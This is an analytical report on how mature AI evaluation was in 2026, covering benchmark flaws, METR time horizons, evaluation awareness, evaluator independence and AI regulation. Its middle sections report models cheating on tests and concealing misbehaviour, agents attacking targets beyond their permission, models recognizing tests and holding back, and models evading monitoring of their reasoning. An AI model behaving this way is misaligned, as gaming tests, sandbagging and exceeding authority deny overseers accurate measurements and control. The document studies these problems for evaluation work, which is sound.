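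Measuring can also change the object. De Luc found that putting a thermometer into his airless water brought air back in, so he had to purge the water with the thermometer already inside. A model that recognizes a test poses a harder problem, because testers can't remove this ability through more careful preparation, and more capable models may recognize tests better.

Thermometry therefore suggests that AI evaluators needn't wait for a theory of intelligence to improve their tests, since scientists improved their thermometers for more than a century before they had a satisfactory theory of heat. But those scientists could keep checking their instruments against ice and steam, which behaved in much the same way each time.

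### The social sciences as a model

Some concepts may never have a standard meaning. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference abstract about Chang's ideas, argues that scientists can standardize the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) argues that much of AI evaluation is closer to measuring quality of life, and proposes modeling it on how social scientists measure contested ideas such as democracy.

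Their framework, which they adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The expanded version, *Position*, applies them to text that demeans social groups:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the idea | All views of what counts as demeaning, for any group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition tied to something observable | Patterns such as comparing women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
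| Measurement instruments | The procedures and tools for finding it | Instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts |
| Measurements | The results | The number of such patterns in a set of replies |

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 replies, annotators might count 12 comparisons to animals, 5 to objects and 3 to diseases, for a total of 20. A second count might also give 20. But members of the groups might object that the definition leaves out slurs, or replies that call people with disabilities "inspirational". A more careful count wouldn't answer them, because they disagree with the definition. Someone also had to decide that a comparison to a disease counts the same as a comparison to an object.

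Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. As a result, outsiders can learn what a benchmark's designers meant only by studying its questions and scoring rules. *Position* notes that the MATH benchmark connects mathematical reasoning to solving problems, while FrontierMath connects it to contributing to research. A model could improve on only one of them even if neither test is faulty.

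Once researchers have a definition, they can check whether a test's results match those of a trusted test of the same concept, differ from those of tests of other concepts, and predict something outside the test. They should also consider what people will do with the results. For example, a company that used the count above to suppress demeaning text might also block replies to people with disabilities who wanted help writing about their own lives.

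*Position* answers the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science. It argues that people use these systems for subjective human tasks, so many of the relevant concepts are social. This is convincing for stereotypes or emotional dependence, but less so for some dangerous capabilities, since a model either finds a working flaw in a piece of software or doesn't. Even there, someone has to define how much human help is allowed and which flaws are serious enough to count.

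The social sciences are also an odd choice as a model of maturity. Adcock and Collier wrote their 2001 article because they thought political scientists paid too little attention to whether their measurements captured the intended concepts. AI evaluators can borrow a method for bringing disagreements into the open, though it won't necessarily settle them.

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) extend the framework to cover sampling. They describe every evaluation as measuring an amount of a concept in instances from a population, and ask researchers to define all four terms. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search chatbot stereotypes people in ordinary use. If attackers get a stereotype from 20% of their prompts and ordinary users from 0.2%, a team that samples the attackers' prompts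 will overstate the rate a hundredfold, even with a perfect definition of stereotyping. The framework doesn't cover what a company should do about a rate of 0.2%.

### Different measurements at different layers

Perrier would use both metrology and the social sciences. He divides an AI system into five layers: hardware, supporting software, the model, its behavior on tasks, and its effects in a wider setting. Engineers can measure the hardware's voltage and energy use in standard units, with full traceability. For behavior such as scheming, he draws on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits from patterns of answers.

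This seems a sensible division, but it is a research program with no new measurements, and its strongest methods apply to the quantities that safety evaluators least need to measure. A laboratory can measure very accurately how much electricity a training run used without learning whether the model will help someone make a weapon. To infer capability from energy, researchers would need a law connecting the two. They would need an independent measure of capability to establish that law, much as scientists needed an independent measure of temperature to learn how mercury expands.

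## Frontier evaluations in 2026 against Apollo's six questions

Apollo Research listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer. Nearly three years later, testers have published enough about the most capable, or "frontier", models to try answering them. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. All three have published weaknesses in tests they relied on, so other testers may well have worse problems that nobody has described.

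### Coding tests that reject correct code

Apollo's first question is what precisely an evaluation measures. From August 2024 until early 2026, AI companies commonly reported coding ability using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests from the original project.

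OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and dropping the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%).

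In 49 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

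The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that ceiling. Some of the rise may also have come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, which it knew from information on a later release of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole rise, although OpenAI doesn't claim that they account for it.

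To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find the opposite fault, a test so weak that incomplete code passes. OpenAI did find that fault in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated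 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. No model could score above 70% without passing some broken tasks, so the top model must have passed at least a third of them, even if it also passed every working task. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements.

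OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark when its models fail, but it also published evidence that its own model's successes were inflated. The best-known coding benchmarks therefore do poorly on Apollo's question, because they measured some mixture of skill, memorization and luck in guessing what a hidden test required. The audits are a sign of progress, though the first came 18 months after OpenAI released the benchmark.

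### Few long tasks, and only tidy ones

METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete are a good illustration of coverage, Apollo's second concern. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as a measure of difficulty. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

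GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would therefore learn much more from adding different tasks than from running the same ones more often.

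By 2026 the suite had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models well. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solved three of those five tasks, a 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from 23% to 88%. The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

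The suite also covers few kinds of work. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and have answers a program can check. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

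In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

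These results suggest that the old suite lacked difficult kinds of work as well as long tasks. Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to write tests for, so a suite made up of them will favor the abilities that training has improved most. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a trial of six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of general capability.

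METR can say fairly precisely what its suite covers, which is an improvement on 2024. But until November, the suite had few tasks of the lengths the best models were reaching.

### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

Apollo's third question is about how a system performs under different conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a model must work out what to do. The model plays through a harness, software that passes it information about the puzzle and carries out its moves. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its flagship model, reported a score of 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. The higher score used a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use.

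The model was the same, so nearly all of the 37.2 points it lost with the Standard harness came from the software around it. This swing in OpenAI's flagship shows that test conditions still matter a great deal, whereas the 76-point swings in Apollo's evidence from 2023 could have reflected a weakness of small, early models. ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case because a model has to keep track of a long series of moves, so its score depends heavily on how the harness handles its memory.

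The 62.7% score is probably better for comparing models from different companies because the other models can use the same harness, though a neutral harness may still suit one model better than another. The 99.9% score is more useful for estimating the most that a model can do. If these were scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation with a threshold of 80%, a tester using the Standard harness would have cleared this model, while one using the Provider Adapter would have stopped its release.

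The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested both conditions, which showed how much the harness mattered. It also warned that its closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture real-world complexity. Evaluators in 2026 could therefore measure robustness, but they often found that scores weren't robust. When a score was published for only one set of conditions, readers couldn't tell whether it was robust.

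### One set of runs, three time horizons

Apollo's fourth question is whether testers get the same results when they repeat a test. METR (2026) had trouble getting a single result from one set of runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed what the hidden tests checked for. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

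The model's time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR excluded the runs, it had no data on several long tasks, and the upper end of the interval became more than five years of full-time work.

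The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the choice of scoring rule made as much difference as about 32 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

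An agreed rule would solve only part of the problem. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find possible cheating, and then several people review the runs. Another team might miss a case or disagree about one. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second laboratory could get a different number of cheating runs from the same model.

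METR's trend over time is easier to reproduce than the individual horizons. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger suite and new testing software, and most of the new values were within the old intervals. In November, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

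An error that distorts every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Suppose one model has a horizon of 10 hours and the next has 20, but the people METR timed took 2.3 times as long as they should have. The correct horizons are then 4.3 and 8.7 hours, and the second is still double the first. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data. The analysis is a blog post, and AI wrote most of its code, but the code is public and METR can check it.

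METR couldn't be as open in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't reproduce the reasoning behind them.

Evaluations in 2026 were repeatable enough to show that models were improving quickly, but often not enough to support a decision that depended on one model's score.

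### What a rate of zero leaves open

For its fifth question, Apollo suggested a guarantee that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance under normal use. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra did so 0% of the time, which looks even better than Apollo's 1 in 10,000.

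A fall from 48% to zero is a large improvement on that test, but readers need to know the number of independent cases to judge how much the zero shows. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 cases without a failure would support an upper limit of only 3%. Any limit would also apply only to the version tested. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it exceeded its authority in internal tests.

METR says it doesn't report a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99 times in 100, because measuring it would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If 1 task in 100 is impossible, even a perfect model fails 1% of the time, which is all the failure a 99% threshold allows. An evaluation with as many broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro would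 be useless for measuring a 99% time horizon.

Evaluators therefore give a judgment about serious harms. METR wrote that it did "not believe" GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI sorts models into risk categories. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the official system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology. These conclusions may be right, and aviation regulators also rely on judgment where they can't calculate a probability. But judging that a model is below a threshold or belongs in a category doesn't put an upper bound on how often harm will happen, so the field has made little progress on Apollo's fifth question.

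### A hacking test that was meant to last

Apollo's sixth question was how accurately results on current systems predict the behavior of future ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

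GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also solved every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The results therefore went from complete failure to near-complete success, with no model in between. Schaeffer and colleagues said that scoring only the final result could produce this kind of jump. Testers who record how far each attempt gets are more likely to see such a change coming.

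Zero Energy was also harder than UK AISI's earlier tests because it had no planted route for the attacker to find, so the model had to find its own way in. That should have made the prediction more likely to hold. UK AISI says the results show only the models' minimum capabilities.

The institute's published trend had also been too low. In May 2026, the institute reported that the newest models were doing better on cyber tasks than expected from earlier results. Underestimating dangerous capabilities is more harmful than overestimating them, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

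Other predictions have been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam is right that people shouldn't apply METR's horizons directly to real jobs, but METR gives the same warning. Its tasks are tidier than most work, and it compares models with people who have little background knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to an experienced employee's working day.

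Trends in test scores have predicted fairly well whether models will improve, but poorly when a model will pass a particular hacking test or how useful it will be at work. Practical decisions depend mostly on those last two questions.

### When the model recognizes the test

All six questions rest on the assumption that a system behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Apollo's question about different conditions comes closest to covering evaluation awareness, but a tester can vary the prompt, the tools and the task and still observe the system only in tests.

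In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognized when it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Later that year, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, examined whether training could stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training reduced such behavior in OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. However, the models often reasoned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief by itself made them behave better. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

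Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, but never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.98%. If it recognizes 20.6%, they will measure 0.79%, which is still a reasonable estimate. If it recognizes 95%, they will measure 0.05%, one-twentieth of the real rate.

Testers could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests the model didn't recognize, if they knew that share. But they can usually count only the cases in which the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, and it may recognize others without mentioning them. Discarding the runs that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining runs still include any tests the model recognized without saying so, and they may over-represent the tasks that looked most realistic.

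METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this changes the meaning of a result. The model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, cheated openly and concealed misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual pre-release tests can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

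GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% for going beyond its permitted targets came only months later. The score could mean that OpenAI had improved the model's behavior, or that the model had become better at recognizing that kind of test. Later evidence gives some reason for caution. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

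A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but two outside evaluators got different results. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and held back. The testers used different tasks, which could also explain the disagreement. The testers could learn more by removing the details that make a task look like a test and checking whether the score rises.

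### What Volkswagen's software did to a good test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that evaluation awareness, or something very like it, can defeat an established testing regime. American regulators had been measuring car emissions for decades, and their test was mature by most of Apollo's standards. It used an agreed quantity, calibrated instruments and a standard driving cycle that a laboratory could repeat on rollers.

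The test was easy to recognize because it was repeatable. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the software used signals such as steering wheel position, the car's speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

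AI evaluators face a similar trade-off. If every laboratory uses the same questions in the same format, the results are easier to compare, but a model has more opportunity to learn what a test looks like. Varying the tasks and their format makes tests harder to recognize but comparisons less precise.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, so investigators could find the instructions and order the company to remove them. A developer has no such code to delete when a model learns to recognize tests during training, which can happen without anybody intending it. Testers could also change the few signals the cars relied on by driving them on an ordinary road, but a model can use any implausible detail in a task, and testers may not know which one it used.

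The road measurements that exposed the cars would work only partly for AI. A diesel engine produces exhaust whenever it runs, but a few days of monitoring might miss a dangerous action that a model would take only once in a million tasks. Nobody can safely let a model help with a real biological weapon to check whether it was holding back in laboratory tests.

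## Standards, independent evaluators and law in 2026

Better tests achieve little if a developer can choose a friendly tester, edit the report or ignore the result. People who want AI evaluation to mature therefore also look for agreed standards, independent testers, incident reporting, and consequences known before a test begins. All of these now exist in some form, but the standards are voluntary and the main American audit requirement doesn't start until 2028.

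### Standards for tests and for testers

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks and the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science both cover how to run a test, and both are voluntary. According to UK AISI, the network's members hope that agreeing on good practice will make evaluations easier to compare.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards body ISO, applies to organizations instead of tests. It sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, and an outside body can certify that a company meets them. A certified developer has procedures for assessing risk, but the certificate doesn't show how well those procedures measure what a particular model can do. This standard is voluntary too, although a customer can require it in a contract.

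OpenAI wants outside evaluators to state what kind of claim a test was designed to support, such as what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Such a statement would have helped readers interpret GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Other standards cover the tester's relationship with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organizations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 covers access to the model, payment that depends on the findings, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. It is voluntary, and an evaluator could meet every condition and still run a poor test.

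The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-step process in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). A developer's internal team first assesses what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may confirm the results or add expertise at either step "where appropriate", so they supplement the developer's assessment but do not replace it.

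### What AEF-1 doesn't ask

One condition of AEF-1 is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that this question misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist answer was "No", which was correct because job talks aren't employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. A former OpenAI employee also worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the checklist for that report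 didn't show his earlier job.

Medicine and other sciences have long had rules on competing interests. The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. American heart associations also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. A member of their panels with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

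AEF-1 is weaker on evaluators' ties to a developer's competitors. It requires evaluators to disclose any ownership stake a competitor has in them, but its rule against control mentions only the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its evaluators in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The investment doesn't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the shares, but a reader of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know about it.

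The rule on past employment would be easy to copy, whether or not AI tests resemble drug trials. But a complete ban on former employees would exclude many people who understand the most advanced models, because they learned about them at the companies that build them.

Disclosure does less to stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, partly so that they don't become too close to the developer. An evaluator whose turn is ending also has less to lose by publishing bad news, though its successor has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

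The Forum's independence is also in dispute. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and charitable foundations associated with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman later added that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These ties are weaker evidence of bias than payment from the developer would be, but disclosing them would let readers judge for themselves.

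### Who controls access and payment

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges. Six companies, including these two, then signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Outside evaluators still depend heavily on developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that people who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely control what outsiders test and publish, and they cite reports of very short deadlines.

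The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1's rule on control. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they test. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. That would have been useful for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose biology results differed between OpenAI and two outside testers.

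It is harder to keep companies that pay for evaluations from influencing them. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organizations, discuss a common fund that would separate these companies from the evaluators. Medicine relies instead on officials with the legal power to refuse approval. AI evaluators paid from a common fund would still need someone to require developers to give them access to their systems.

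### What European law means by the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is precise because engineers can count operations. Like early aviation law, it relies on what officials can already check.

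The act is much less precise about testing. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score. A Code of Practice adds detail, and developers can sign it as one way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, a framework for managing serious risks.

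These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks before its powers took effect, the European Commission was still working out who was qualified to do this testing. Its *Call for participants* (2026), published that day, invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how well qualified outside evaluators should be. The Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop report.

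One advantage of leaving the test to the "state of the art", rather than writing one into law, is that a developer's duty becomes more demanding as methods improve, without a new vote. American aviation regulators, by contrast, took 25 years to add one recommendation on rudder controls to their system safety rule.

The disadvantage is that experts may disagree about the state of the art. METR estimated very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on which of three ways it counted cheating. If regulators treated 40 hours as a warning level, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. A developer and the Commission could each defend a different number as competent work. Voluntary guidance may then gain some legal force, because a developer that ignored it would struggle to show that its tests were up to date.

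### American audits

American states have concentrated more on who does the checking. Kalkar and colleagues describe several new laws and a federal bill:

| Law or bill | Status in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | Lets a state commission study whether independent verification organizations would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May | Starts a pilot in which up to five such organizations assess AI systems against state risk standards |
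| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July | Requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September | Creates an official designation for verification organizations, but doesn't require developers to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July | Would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed organization every six months |

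Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to have an outside audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 315 as requiring qualified professionals to audit a developer for "catastrophic risk assessments". The requirement specifies who does the audit and how often, but not which test they use or what result is acceptable.

An auditor could check that the developer ran the tests it had promised, kept the records and sent the results to the right people, which is a kind of work accountants already know how to do. An auditor could also repeat the tests with better elicitation and judge whether the developer had underestimated its model's capabilities, but that requires measurement methods the field still lacks. If Illinois auditors do only the first, easier kind of work, a developer could pass its audit with a bad test that it documented carefully.

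California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether to require evaluators inside the companies building the most powerful AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

These laws are evidence against a strict reading of Apollo Research's stages, in which comprehensive laws come only after a field has formal standards. Lawmakers have acted earlier, as they did with aircraft and drugs. But these laws mostly require developers to test, keep records and let someone check them. Apollo's argument is more convincing for laws that tie a penalty to a particular score, which these don't.

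Kalkar and colleagues also caution that a passed audit should apply only to the version, uses and operating conditions that the auditor examined. This restriction resembles aviation's operating limits. If a developer updates its model every few months, an annual audit would cover the current version for only part of the year.

### Reporting what goes wrong

The EU has adopted part of drug regulators' practice of collecting reports after release. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a near miss would not meet the definition.

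California's SB 53, from 2025, is wider in one respect because it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

A developer often has to recognize a near miss in its own records before anyone can report it, and a model that conceals what it did makes that harder. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, could start from the wreckage. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents as well as models, so that developers aren't the only ones investigating.

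### A dropped promise and a shelved model

A mature field also defines the consequences of each result. Two decisions by developers in 2026 moved in opposite directions, and neither met that standard.

In February, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's response to a test result therefore depends partly on its lead, which can't be measured by testing its own model. Two models with identical results a year apart could be treated differently because the lead had changed.

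Anthropic explained the change at length and had a serious argument for it, which is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Aviation avoids this problem because the regulator applies the same rule to every manufacturer.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision is better evidence that tests can affect a release than any promise would be, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

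It is weaker evidence of a defined consequence. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework left all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. If that is still true, different executives could have released the model after seeing the same results. Outsiders could more easily predict the next decision if OpenAI published the rate of unauthorized actions that blocks a release.

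### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The two companies scored highest in a study of such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other industries. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100% by how fully the developer's framework covered it. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

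Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated what a developer would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 26% | 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 21% | 28% | 39% |
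| Treating risks | 21% | 41% | 38% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 35% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 33% | 54% |

Anthropic leads because of its scores on governance and risk treatment. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds for test results, it trailed OpenAI and Meta and tied with Google DeepMind and xAI. The scores are for its May 2025 policy, so they don't reflect the dropped pledge.

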